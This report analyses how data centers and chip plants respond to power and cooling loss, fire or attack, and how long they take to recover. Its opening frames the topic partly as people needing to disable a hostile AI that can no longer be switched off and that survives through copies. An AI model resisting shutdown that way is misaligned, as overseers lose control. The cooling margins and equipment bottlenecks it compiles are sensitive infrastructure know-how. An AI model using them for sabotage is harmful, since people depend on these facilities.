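# How vulnerable data centers and chip plants are to strikes and sabotage

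## What data centers and chip plants are made of

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses servers and the power, cooling and network links they need. A chip plant, or fab, is a factory that makes integrated circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Advanced AI needs both. Chip plants make AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's A100 that do the calculations for training and running AI models, and data centers hold those chips and keep them running. The largest sites of either kind cost billions of dollars, take years to build and are too big to hide.

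The vulnerability of data centers and chip plants matters in two situations. A human enemy might try to disable machines that people depend on, or people might need to disable the machines running a hostile AI, meaning one that works against the people who built it and that they can no longer switch off in the ordinary way. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that rival states deter each other by threatening each other's AI projects, belongs with the first. The engineering is the same in both situations, but an enemy gains something from every site it disables, while people fighting a hostile AI may gain very little until they have reached almost every place where a copy could run. The spare generators and backup sites that protect a hospital's records would also protect the AI.

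### Inside a data center

Electricity arrives from the grid at thousands of volts and must be reduced to less than one volt to run a chip. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of stages that each lower the voltage and raise the current. A transformer makes the first big reduction, to 480 volts in the layout that *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes, and also isolates the site electrically from the grid. Distribution units then carry the power to the racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold the servers. A conventional rack supplies 48 volts of direct current internally, and small converters beside each chip lower this to the voltage the chip needs.

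Current is power divided by voltage, so a one-megawatt rack running at 48 volts would need about 20,000 amperes. That much current is very hard to carry through a cabinet, so designers of AI racks are moving to 800 volts.

The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the transformer and the racks. It is a bank of batteries with a converter on either side, one turning alternating current into direct current to charge the batteries and the other turning it back. If the grid fails, the batteries carry the load at once while diesel generators start, which takes 10 to 30 seconds according to *Data Center Power*, a guide from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body. Operators normally install enough generators to power the whole facility, so a very large site needs many of them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, mentions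 plans for one American AI site with 238. Some AI campuses also burn natural gas on site as a main source of power but keep diesel as a short-term backup, partly because diesel generators on the gigawatt scale could pass a threshold in American air-pollution law within a few hours of running.

The International Energy Agency estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center. Storage and networking equipment use up to about 5% each. Cooling uses from 7% at an efficient giant site to more than 30% at an inefficient company-owned one.

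Nearly all the power that enters a server leaves it as heat, which the cooling system must carry outdoors. Fans and air conditioners are enough for ordinary servers. In a cool climate, outside air can provide much of the cooling without refrigeration, which is called free cooling. AI servers run too hot for air alone, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the room. According to Epoch AI, most sites then cool that water in one of two ways. A water-cooled chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, moves the heat into an outer loop of water that partly evaporates in a cooling tower. An air-cooled chiller instead blows outside air across its coils and uses far less water.

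The last part is the network. Switches connect the servers to one another, and routers and fiber-optic cables connect the site to its users and to other sites.

Operators expect all this equipment to fail sometimes, so they buy more than they need. Engineers write N for just enough units to carry the load, N+1 for one spare and 2N for a complete second set. Uptime Institute certifies data centers and surveys the industry each year. In the 2026 survey behind its *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), only about 3% of owners and operators reported N, with no spares, for power equipment and 4% for cooling. Spares work well for breakdowns, which mostly affect one machine at a time, but they protect less well against an event that disables the spare along with the original.

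### How an AI campus differs from an ordinary site

A full cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia accelerators draws about 120 kilowatts, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026), far more than most data center racks. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that the typical rack in their sample drew about 11 kilowatts, or 7.8 without a small number of very dense sites. The most common figure was still 4 to 5 kilowatts, and about three quarters of facilities had no rack at 30 kilowatts or above. A single room of the Nvidia cabinets can hold more computing power than an entire older data center, and the equipment in it can be worth more.

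The sites are also bigger. In Uptime Institute's survey, 40% of data centers had less than 3 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, and 24% had 30 megawatts or more, twice the share of three years earlier. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest AI site operating in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts and the largest one under construction at about 2,263 megawatts when completed in 2028. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch also finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

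A large AI data center is usually several buildings. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator, with 10 kilometers as a rough limit. One campus in its guide covers 3.5 square kilometers and will cost $32 billion, with computing equipment the largest expense. Losing one hall can therefore be very different from losing the whole data center, and a report is hard to use if it doesn't specify which it means. Owners can't easily hide these sites, because the rows of chillers outside the halls are plainly visible in satellite images.

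Ordinary cloud companies get much of their reliability from spreading work over several sites. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centers with their own power and network. Zones in a region lie up to about 100 kilometers apart and share no generators or cooling equipment, but they are close enough for synchronous replication, in which the system writes each piece of data in two places before it treats the write as complete. The distance is supposed to keep one event from stopping two zones. AWS's examples of such events include power and water failures, cut fiber, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not deliberate attack. An attacker can choose to hit a second zone, and the air strikes of 2026 showed that this is a practical risk.

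Training a large AI model is hard to spread across sites this way. Thousands of accelerators work in sync, each doing the same computation on different data and exchanging results with the others, so developers pack them close together. Epoch AI's best guess was that training in a single data center would remain the norm for the next two years, though it called this far from certain. Running a finished model for users is easier to spread out, because copies in different places can each serve different users.

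### Inside a chip plant

A chip plant builds circuits up in layers. One tool lays a thin film on the wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner prints a pattern in the resist, further tools etch or alter the material underneath, and the wafer goes round again. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometers (millionths of a millimeter), and the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to four months, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV scanners, the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light print the coarser layers. A finished wafer yields hundreds of chips, by the account of the Belgian research center imec in *How are microchips made?*

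All this happens in a clean room, where filters and fans keep the air's purity, temperature and humidity within narrow limits. One speck of dust can ruin a chip. The strictest clean rooms allow no more than 10 particles of 100 to 200 nanometers per cubic meter of air and none larger, while a modern hospital has about 10,000 particles in the same volume.

Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a plant with four levels, three of which support the clean room. Fans and filters sit above it. On the level directly below, thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets serve the clean room's tools, and pipes bring the tools gases and liquids and take away waste. The lowest level holds the electrical panels, main pipes, chillers and compressors. A typical Intel plant has about 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, costs about $10 billion and takes three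 to five years to build. Most companies whose names are on AI chips do not own such a plant. Nvidia, for example, designs its accelerators and pays a manufacturer such as TSMC of Taiwan to make them.

Because each wafer spends months inside, a working chip plant is always full of half-made chips, which manufacturers call work in progress. The number of wafers in the plant is the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time each one stays. To use round numbers, a plant that started 1,000 wafers a day and took 100 days to process each one would have 100,000 inside at any time. An accident that ruined these wafers could therefore spoil months of production even if it left every tool intact. A data center has no close equivalent to this stock of unfinished goods.

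### Four kinds of harm, two kinds of recovery

News reports tend to use "knocked out" for very different events. Grouping these events by what the owner must do afterwards helps to distinguish them.

The mildest effect of an attack is an interruption, in which work stops but nothing breaks. A data center can restart once power or cooling returns. AI developers save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and resume training from the last one, so a short stop tends to do less harm to a training run than to a service with customers waiting. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that operators will pay more than ten times as much for electricity to keep up work promised to customers on demand as they will for interruptible jobs such as early-stage training. Interruptions do more harm at chip plants. A stop can spoil wafers in the middle of a step, and the tools may then need requalification,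 which means testing and adjusting each one until it makes good chips again.

Repairable damage comes next, such as a flooded room, a burst pipe or a scorched cable run. How long it lasts depends on whether parts, skilled workers and safe access to the building are available.

When equipment is beyond repair, recovery time depends mainly on the lead time for a replacement (the wait between order and delivery). *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* reports that large power transformers now take up to four years to obtain, roughly double the wait in 2021. Song and colleagues report that a new data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, and that a new grid connection can take far longer. An owner with a spare transformer avoids most of the wait, so recovery from identical damage can take one company weeks and another years.

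Lost data, unlike lost equipment, can't be bought again, so it can be recovered only from a copy kept elsewhere. Cloud customers can keep copies in several zones of a region, but AWS does not automatically copy their data from one region to another. A customer who never arranged this could lose everything in a disaster that destroyed the whole region. A trained AI model is also data, so if a copy exists elsewhere, destroying the building does not destroy the model. This helps a company recover from an attack, but it also makes a hostile AI harder to get rid of.

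Service recovery, when users have their service back from any location, is different from site recovery, when the damaged building works again. A bank with live copies in two zones might be serving customers again within minutes of a fire, while the burnt hall stays shut for a year. A writer could defensibly say that the outage lasted minutes or that it lasted a year, and much of the argument about how fragile data centers are arises because writers mean different kinds of recovery.

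Distance hardly hinders the recovery of AI services. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer, so users would barely notice if the work moved across a continent. It is harder to find idle accelerators at the other end. If every chip is busy, restoring one service means displacing another. Chip plants have even less spare capacity to fall back on, unless a second plant already makes the same chip.

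### Stock and flow

Data centers hold the installed compute, the total computing power of the accelerators already in place. Chip plants supply the new chips that add to this stock and replace old ones. Destroying a data center immediately removes some of the installed compute. Running models would continue to run after the destruction of a chip plant, and data centers would feel the effect only after the chips already made had passed through the supply chain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a further lag between the sale of a chip and its first use.

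Sales of AI hardware are growing so fast that one year's sales are about as large as the existing stock, whereas in most industries the stock is far larger. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold or delivered up to its release at more than 15 million. That figure is now out of date, since Google's TPU chips alone added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so roughly two thirds of the computing power in place at the end of that year was less than a year old. Quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

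By rough arithmetic, if sales grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, everything ever sold adds up to 1/ln(2.5), or about 1.1 years, of sales at today's rate. If an attack destroyed a tenth of the world's stock but left the chip plants alone, new production would make up the loss in ln(1.1)/ln(2.5) of a year, a little over five weeks. If instead every chip plant stopped for a year and no data center was damaged, installed compute would not fall, but at the end of the year it would be 40% of what it would otherwise have been.

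The five-week figure understates how long recovery would take. It is based on the whole world's output, but the owner of the ruined site would have to compete with every other buyer for those chips. The new accelerators would also be unusable without a powered and cooled building. If the attack destroyed the building too, the recovery time would depend on how long it took to rebuild and to get transformers.

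The 40% figure leaves out aging, which matters little over one year. A third of the operators in Uptime Institute's survey replace their servers every three years or sooner, and 18% wait six years or more. Many of the early replacements are presumably made for economic reasons, and owners who couldn't buy new servers would keep old ones running longer. An attack on chip plants could slow an AI developer that needs ever more computing power, but a hostile AI already running on installed chips could continue for years.

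## What happens to a data center that loses power or cooling

When the grid fails, the servers in a data center normally keep running on batteries until the generators start. The cooling often stops, because many owners connect their pumps and chillers to the generators but not to the batteries. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes this as typical. Until the generators start, the servers give off as much heat as before, with very little to carry it away.

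Refrigeration takes longer to come back than power does. A restarting chiller first checks its control board, compressor, oil and water. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* (Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, 2013), a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, puts the whole restart at 10 to 15 minutes, or 4 to 5 for newer designs. Any power cut longer than about five milliseconds usually forces a restart, so even a brief cut that batteries cover for the servers can leave them without refrigeration for ten minutes. The chiller may have to restart again when the site switches back from its generators to the grid.

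### What spare equipment promises

An N+1 design has one spare unit, so it has no spare while a unit is out for maintenance. A 2N design has two full sets of equipment, normally on separate circuits, so the data center can keep running if the owner shuts down or loses either set.

Suppose a hall needs four generators and each has a 1% chance of failing to start. With exactly four, the hall will be short of power in about 4% of grid failures. With a spare fifth generator, it will be short only if two or more fail, which happens in about 0.1% of grid failures.

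Engineers also build redundancy into liquid cooling. A coolant distribution unit is a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that circulates liquid through the racks. According to Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), operators may put a spare pump and a second power connection in each unit, and install spare units in the building.

### How fast a room heats up

The temperature of anything that is heated and not cooled rises at a rate equal to the heating power divided by the mass times the specific heat, which is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree:

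rate of rise = P / (m × c)

A server room that holds 2,000 cubic meters of air contains about 2,400 kilograms of it, and each kilogram needs about 1,000 joules to warm by 1°C. One megawatt of servers releases a million joules of heat per second. If cooling stopped and the air alone absorbed that heat, the air would warm by 1°C every 2.4 seconds and go from 25°C to 45°C in 48 seconds.

Real rooms heat more slowly because the air passes heat to the racks, the walls and the floor. Lin and colleagues assumed that each rack weighed 545 kilograms and drew 4 kilowatts. A megawatt would power 250 such racks, which would weigh 136 tonnes in total. At roughly 500 joules per kilogram per degree, they would absorb nearly 30 times as much heat as the air for the same rise in temperature. If the racks and the air warmed together, their temperature would rise by one degree about every 70 seconds.

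When a data center loses cooling, the air at first heats faster than everything else in the room, by 5°C a minute or more in the white paper's estimate. It then heats more slowly as everything else absorbs heat. *Rate of Heating Analysis of Data Centers during Power Shutdown* (2011) describes the decline in the rate as exponential, with a time constant that depends on the room's heat capacity and the surface area of its racks.

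Water helps even more, but only if pumps are moving it. Less than 600 liters absorbs as much heat per degree of warming as all the air in the 2,000-cubic-meter room, and a data center may have many times that much water in its pipes.

Lin and colleagues modeled these effects together in a 400-kilowatt room with no backup batteries for its cooling. The air warmed sharply for a minute, until the generators restarted the fans and pumps. It cooled for a while, then heated up again as the water in the pipes warmed. By the time the chiller restarted after 12 minutes, the air had reached about 41°C, above the equipment's limit of 32°C, and it stayed above the limit until about the seventeenth minute. With a chiller that restarted in 5 minutes, the peak was about 37°C. When the model also included batteries for the fans and pumps and a 2.3-cubic-meter tank of chilled water, the air never exceeded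 the limit.

Schneider Electric sells cooling equipment, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the conclusion rests on ordinary physics. Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) similarly puts the tolerable length of a cooling failure at minutes rather than seconds. Rooms with more power per rack have less time. In the white paper's model, tripling the load to 1,200 kilowatts in the same number of racks raised the chilled water needed to cover a 12-minute restart from 4.9 to 26.5 cubic meters.

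### Why liquid-cooled racks have less time

A megawatt of AI servers fits in about eight cabinets of 120 kilowatts each. Even if each cabinet weighed three times as much as one of the white paper's racks, there would be only a tenth as much metal to absorb the heat. Most of that metal is also too far from the chips to help in the first seconds. When the coolant stops flowing, the heat goes mainly into the small plate on top of each chip and the liquid left inside the plate.

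*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) reports how quickly liquid-cooled servers throttle, or slow their chips to reduce heat, when their coolant pumps stop. The researchers switched off both pumps on a rack of 14 servers at Binghamton University. With coolant at 45°C, the hottest type of server began throttling after 23 seconds at full load, 56 seconds at a quarter load and about 5 minutes when idle. Coolant at 20°C lengthened the full-load time only to 34 seconds. Switching off just one pump cut the flow by about a third, but the chips carried on as normal. In a separate measurement on one server, the same fall in flow warmed the chip by less than 1°C.

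These results allow a rough estimate for newer chips. The chip drew about 140 watts and warmed from about 61°C to its throttling point of 87°C at a little over 1°C a second, so the material absorbing its heat had about the heat capacity of a third of a kilogram of copper. With the same amount of material, a 1,000-watt chip would warm by the same 26°C in about three seconds, though a real one would probably have a larger plate and last somewhat longer. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second, but Vertiv sells this kind of power protection. Independent measurements would settle this, but ASHRAE noted in its call for proposals, which closed in December 2025, that nobody had published data on how fast a liquid-cooled system can safely warm up.

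The margin is likely to shrink further. ASHRAE's *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021) found that manufacturers were raising chip power while lowering the maximum allowed temperature of the chip's lid.

Owners can delay overheating by installing tanks of chilled water and backup batteries for the pumps. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, describes a model built by the engineering firm Cundall. In one scenario with neither precaution, temperatures passed the recommended limits within seconds. Batteries for the pumps and fans helped somewhat, and tanks helped most. The model's tank temperatures matched those from a live test of a mains failure in October 2025 to within 0.2°C. This is good evidence that engineers can design for power cuts they anticipate.

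### Throttling and automatic shutdown

Overheating seldom destroys a chip, because the chip slows itself down (throttles) and then shuts off. Intel calls damage from overheating unlikely for this reason. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives a throttling point of about 85°C for the V100, an older Nvidia accelerator, and normal running temperatures of about 50 to 72°C for AI accelerators in service. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature* gives the example of a fan-cooled card that throttles at 92°C and shuts down at 95°C. In the Binghamton test, throttling alone stopped the temperature from rising, even with both pumps off.

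Whole servers have a similar safeguard. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020), most halt when sensors in their enclosures read above a safety threshold. The same paper cites an industry rule of thumb that equipment running continuously at 37.5°C fails 1.61 times as often as equipment at 20°C. On that rule, an hour at 37.5°C causes about as much wear as 97 minutes at 20°C, so the extra wear is negligible over an afternoon but becomes a concern over a year.

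Operators would prefer to move the work elsewhere before the chips slow down, but a liquid-cooled rack may heat up too quickly for that. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* reports that changing a chip's speed takes about 50 milliseconds, while getting a fairly small language model ready to run on eight V100 GPUs takes about 31 seconds. The busiest Binghamton servers were already throttling by then. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a 25-kilogram module that gives off 5 kilowatts. Without cooling, the module would warm by 0.4°C a second and use up a 25-degree margin in about a minute, so it needs an automatic power cut to protect the hardware, and moving the work can only help keep the service running.

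A data center that loses only its cooling usually shuts down temporarily. Its accelerators still count toward the world's installed compute, and they can run again once the cooling returns. If they were running a hostile AI, they would stop only for as long as people could keep the cooling from being restored.

### When the equipment does get damaged

Automatic shutdown protects processors better than the parts around them. Vertiv notes that memory, power regulators and storage may have no equivalent safeguard. These parts can keep warming in a hot room after the processors have stopped.

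Condensation is a more serious danger. It forms on any surface colder than the dew point, the temperature at which air can hold no more water vapor. If servers stop producing heat while cold liquid keeps flowing, or if humid air gets into the building, droplets can form on pipes and circuit boards. For this reason, ICT Today (2025) recommends that operators of liquid-cooled systems monitor temperature and humidity together.

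Coolant leaks can wet the electronics. Open Compute Project's *Cold Plate Leak Detection and Intervention* traces leaks to ordinary causes such as pipes that expand with heat, incompatible materials and contaminants that corrode the joints. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) found that the temperature inside a rack enclosure barely changes when a leak begins, because the hardware and the air around it absorb the difference. Pressure and humidity change sooner. A prototype that tracked them could raise the alarm two hours before some gradual leaks, enough time to move the work elsewhere and isolate the rack, but it has not yet been proven in a working data center.

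Smoke can ruin equipment that the fire never reached. Its particles settle on circuit boards, where they may corrode the metal or conduct electricity between contacts. Cooling systems that use outside air can also draw in smoke from outside the building. The owner may then have to clean and test thousands of servers before relying on them again.

A sudden loss of power is the mildest of these exceptions. It wipes the servers' working memory and can leave files half written. A training run has to resume from its last checkpoint. Most machines work again once power returns, but some old components that had been running for years may fail when they restart.

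### How long replacements take

An owner whose equipment can't be repaired has to wait behind other buyers for a replacement. The figures below come from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, and from two 2026 articles, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* and Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval*.

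| Equipment | Wait in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Power Magazine |
| The largest transformers | three to five years | The Next Web |
| Transformers that connect a power station to the grid | 144 weeks on average | Power Magazine |
| Smaller distribution transformers, standard designs | 30 to 50 weeks | Simple Thread |
| Switchgear, which routes power and isolates faults | close to a year; some suppliers full through 2028 | Simple Thread; The Next Web |

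Public figures for backup diesel generators and chillers are much scarcer. Gas turbines, which some AI campuses use as their main source of power, are harder to get than either kind of transformer. Simple Thread reports that customers have ordered 110 gigawatts of turbines, while manufacturers can make only 60 to 70, and that Mitsubishi expects turbines ordered now to arrive between 2028 and 2030.

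The long waits for transformers are mostly new. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* put the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Some articles give a pre-2020 wait of 24 to 30 months, but that figure most likely describes only the largest units. If it covered all transformers, today's average of 128 weeks would hardly be an increase.

A data center can be built faster than its main transformer can be replaced. webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026) puts the time to deploy an AI data center at 12 to 18 months. If a fire destroyed a hall and its main transformer, and the owner ordered replacements for both at once, the new hall might be finished a year before it had grid power. That gap would shrink or close if construction took 18 to 36 months, as Song and colleagues estimate. Still, an owner who lost only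 the transformer could wait nearly as long as one who lost the hall too. The wait might also depend on politics, since China has about 60% of the world's capacity to make power transformers, according to webhosting.today.

The owner of a damaged site may have alternatives to waiting out the average lead time for new equipment. It may have spares in storage, or be able to run part of the site right away, for instance by carrying three quarters of the load on three surviving transformers out of four. It can also rent generators and chillers, which suppliers deliver on trailers. Renting works well for a small data center, but trailer-mounted generators commonly supply a megawatt or two each, so a 100-megawatt site would need at least 50 of them, and fuel for all of them every day.

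Large companies can also take equipment from sites they are still building, and plenty of it is on order. Giga Energy's *Lead time delays for data centers* cites a Bloomberg report that American companies planned to open about 12 gigawatts of data centers in 2026, with only about a third of that under active construction. It describes late buyers as shopping for someone else's canceled order. Diverting a transformer restores the damaged site sooner but delays the new one, which is worthwhile if the old site is full of working accelerators and the new one is still empty. The transformer has to suit the damaged site's voltage and load, so this is easiest for a company that builds all its campuses to one design.

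### When several systems fail together

The hall with five generators had a one-in-a-thousand risk of running short of power because its generators failed independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the grid failure comes with a flood that stops all five. The risk rises to about 1.1%, and adding generators in the same place would barely reduce it. An engineer can count the generators on a drawing, but the drawing doesn't show the chance of a flood or an attack.

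Tests and models have the same limitation, because each covers one failure in a building that otherwise works. The Binghamton researchers stopped the pumps while the building's power and chilled water worked normally. The model by Lin and colleagues assumes that the generators start after one minute, and Cundall's live test simulated a mains failure with the rest of the plant working. A large fire or an air strike could break the power supply, the cooling and the roof at the same time, and keep repair crews away.

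One failure can also cause another. Wild reports that in Sydney, the water got so hot while the chillers were off that it caused excess pressure when they restarted, and they could shut down again within minutes. An engineer quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* wants cooling loops, pumps and heat exchangers to be fully independent so that failures don't spread.

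ASHRAE suspects the problem is widespread. It estimates that American owners have probably spent hundreds of billions of dollars on redundant systems for air-cooled data centers, and it thinks those systems are likely to fail when the servers use liquid cooling. It has asked for computer models and laboratory tests, and then for records of failures at working sites.

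## Why a chip plant is slow to build and slow to restart

A chip plant that loses power for an hour may need days or weeks to get back to normal, even if nothing broke, while a data center can often resume the same work later that day. The плant has thousands of half-made wafers inside, and the steps that turn them into chips work only within narrow limits.

Chip plants are slow to build and restart in large part because making chips takes so many steps. If a wafer goes through 500 steps and each one leaves 99.9% of its chips good, about 61% of the chips will work at the end. If every step slips to 99.8%, only about 37% will. A tool that is slightly out of adjustment still runs, and the plant may not discover the faulty chips until weeks later, so engineers check a disturbed tool before using it on real wafers.

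### Why small disturbances cost so much

The clean room stays clean only while its fans run. They push filtered air down from the ceiling and out through holes in the floor, which carries away the particles that people and machines shed. They also keep the pressure slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out rather than in. When the fans stop, particles begin to settle. Wafers moving between tools have some protection because they travel in sealed pods.

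Vibration limits are just as strict. The engineers Eric Ungar and Colin Gordon developed the usual criteria in the 1980s. For leading lithography tools, these criteria let the floor move at only about 3 to 6 micrometers a second, while a person starts to notice vibration at around 100. An earthquake too weak to crack a wall can therefore stop a scanner and leave it needing realignment. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can also matter in work that needs nanometer accuracy.

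The tools also need a constant supply of nitrogen and other gases, very pure water, cooling water, vacuum and electricity. The pure water has to keep circulating even when no tool is using it, because bacteria grow in still water. Under SEMI F47, an industry standard for voltage dips, a tool should keep running if its supply voltage halves for a fifth of a second. Longer dips can stop many tools at once. Unlike data centers, chip plants usually have backup power only for safety systems and the most sensitive equipment.

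An interruption does the most harm to wafers in the middle of a timed step. A furnace may hold a hundred or more wafers for hours while a film grows on them, and if it cools halfway through, the film will have the wrong thickness. Engineers can fix some errors, such as badly printed resist, which they can strip off and print again, but they can't put back material that a tool has etched away. Wafers waiting between steps can also spoil. A freshly cleaned surface starts to react with the air, so the next step has to follow within a set number of hours.

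### The order of a restart

Restarting a chip plant begins with safety checks. Chip plants use some gases that are poisonous and others that catch fire on contact with air. Automatic valves shut off the supply in an emergency, and staff have to confirm that nothing has leaked and that the exhaust system works before others can return. They also look for structural and electrical damage.

Next, staff restart the fans, wipe down surfaces, replace any spoiled filters and count particles until the room is back within its particle limits. This cleaning may take hours after a short power cut and far longer if smoke or water got in. Temperature and humidity also need time to settle.

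Then the plant restores its utilities. Technicians flush the water and gas pipes and test samples for purity, since impure water or gas could contaminate every connected tool. If the pipes have moved, technicians also have to check the connections. Semiconductor Digest describes a large plant as having 2,000 process tools with an average of 50 connections each, or about 100,000 in all.

Requalification starts only when all of this works. For a typical tool, engineers pump the air out of the chamber, check for leaks, bring the tool to its working temperature and run test wafers through it. They measure particles, film thickness or pattern position, then adjust the tool and test again. If they finished 100 tools a day, a plant with 2,000 tools would need 20 days.

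Output recovers more slowly than the number of working tools. Every wafer needs nearly every kind of tool, so the kind in shortest supply limits the whole plant's output. If a plant that normally runs at full capacity has 95% of its tools working again, but only half of one essential kind, it can produce only about half its normal output. A company may therefore still be far from normal production when it announces that most of its tools are running again.

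Meanwhile, other engineers inspect the wafers that were in the plant and decide which can continue, which need a step repeated and which are scrap. Scrapped wafers can be a bigger loss than the production missed during the stop. The example plant from earlier starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 100,000 in progress. If it stops for 10 days and scraps a fifth of those, it loses 10,000 wafers it never started and 20,000 it threw away. The total is equal to 30 days of production, not counting the slow return to full speed. A plant with spare capacity could make up part of the loss later, but a plant that was already full could not.

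If all the work in progress survives, a plant starts producing finished wafers almost as soon as its tools run again, but if none survives, it has nothing to sell until new wafers have gone through every step. ASML now says the whole process takes up to six months, longer than the four months in its introductory guide. Plants have taken from days to months to recover from earthquakes and fires.

### The EUV scanner

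Some tools are much harder to replace than others. The best-known example is the EUV scanner, which makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A current model can print one layer on 220 wafers an hour.

ASML is still the only manufacturer of EUV scanners. It sold 48 in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Four of the 48 were "High-NA" machines, a newer and larger type that prints finer patterns, and the rest were the standard type now in mass production. ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard scanners in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110.

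A buyer waits more than a year between ordering a scanner and receiving it, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Building and testing take less than half of that time. They took about 22 weeks until recently, and ASML hopes to cut that to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. The buyer spends most of the wait in a queue. ASML told reporters in July 2026 that it was close to fully booked for 2027, so a customer ordering late in 2026 would probably wait until 2028. The queue has, if anything, grown since. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter*, ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2030.

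The machine then has to be shipped. Intel's first High-NA scanner came in more than 250 crates, packed into 43 freight containers, which crossed the ocean on several cargo planes and then went by road on 20 trucks. Installing the first machine of this type took 250 engineers and six months, an ASML spokesperson said in Data Center Knowledge's *ASML Shows Off $380M, 165-Ton Machine Behind AI Shift*. Later machines, and the smaller standard ones, presumably take less. ASML can also save time by shipping a scanner early and doing some of the final tests at the customer's plant.

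ASML can't speed this up alone, because it buys about 80% of the materials and parts in its products, by cost, from other companies. It has around 900 such suppliers, and many parts have only one source. The most important supplier is Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, which makes all of ASML's optics. ASML warns investors that if Zeiss couldn't produce them for a long time, ASML would effectively be unable to carry on its business.

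Each High-NA mirror takes around a year to make, according to Zeiss. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that High-NA projection optics have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons, and that the chamber for testing the mirrors weighs more than 150 tons. Expanding the site lets Zeiss work on more mirrors at once but doesn't shorten the time each one takes. ASML has helped to pay for the expansion and had lent Zeiss €1.91 billion by the end of 2025. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Zeiss thinks it can meet the rising demand, though Zeiss has held up scanner production before.

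There is no large stock of used EUV scanners to buy instead. About 95% of the lithography machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. In the second and third quarters of 2026, it sold 199 new machines of all types and 13 used ones.

A chipmaker that lost ten scanners would need about 15% of ASML's output for 2026 to replace them. ASML could move it to the front of the queue, but other customers would wait longer. The chipmaker might do better to divert scanners it had already ordered for a new plant, as the owner of a damaged data center might divert a transformer. The world's existing scanners would keep printing in the meantime, but they would still need spare parts and service, which is why ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support.

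### Replacing a tool or building a whole plant

The time to build a plant depends heavily on where it is. TrendForce and Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* both report average construction times from a study of about 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020. The study comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives more recent estimates from Exyte, a company that designs and builds chip plants.

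| Place | CSET average from start of construction to production | Exyte: permits and design | Exyte: construction | Exyte: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Taiwan | 654 days (21 months) | 6–13 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Europe | 690 days (23 months), including the Middle East | 10–18 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| United States | 736 days (24 months) | 14–20 months | 24 months | 38 months |

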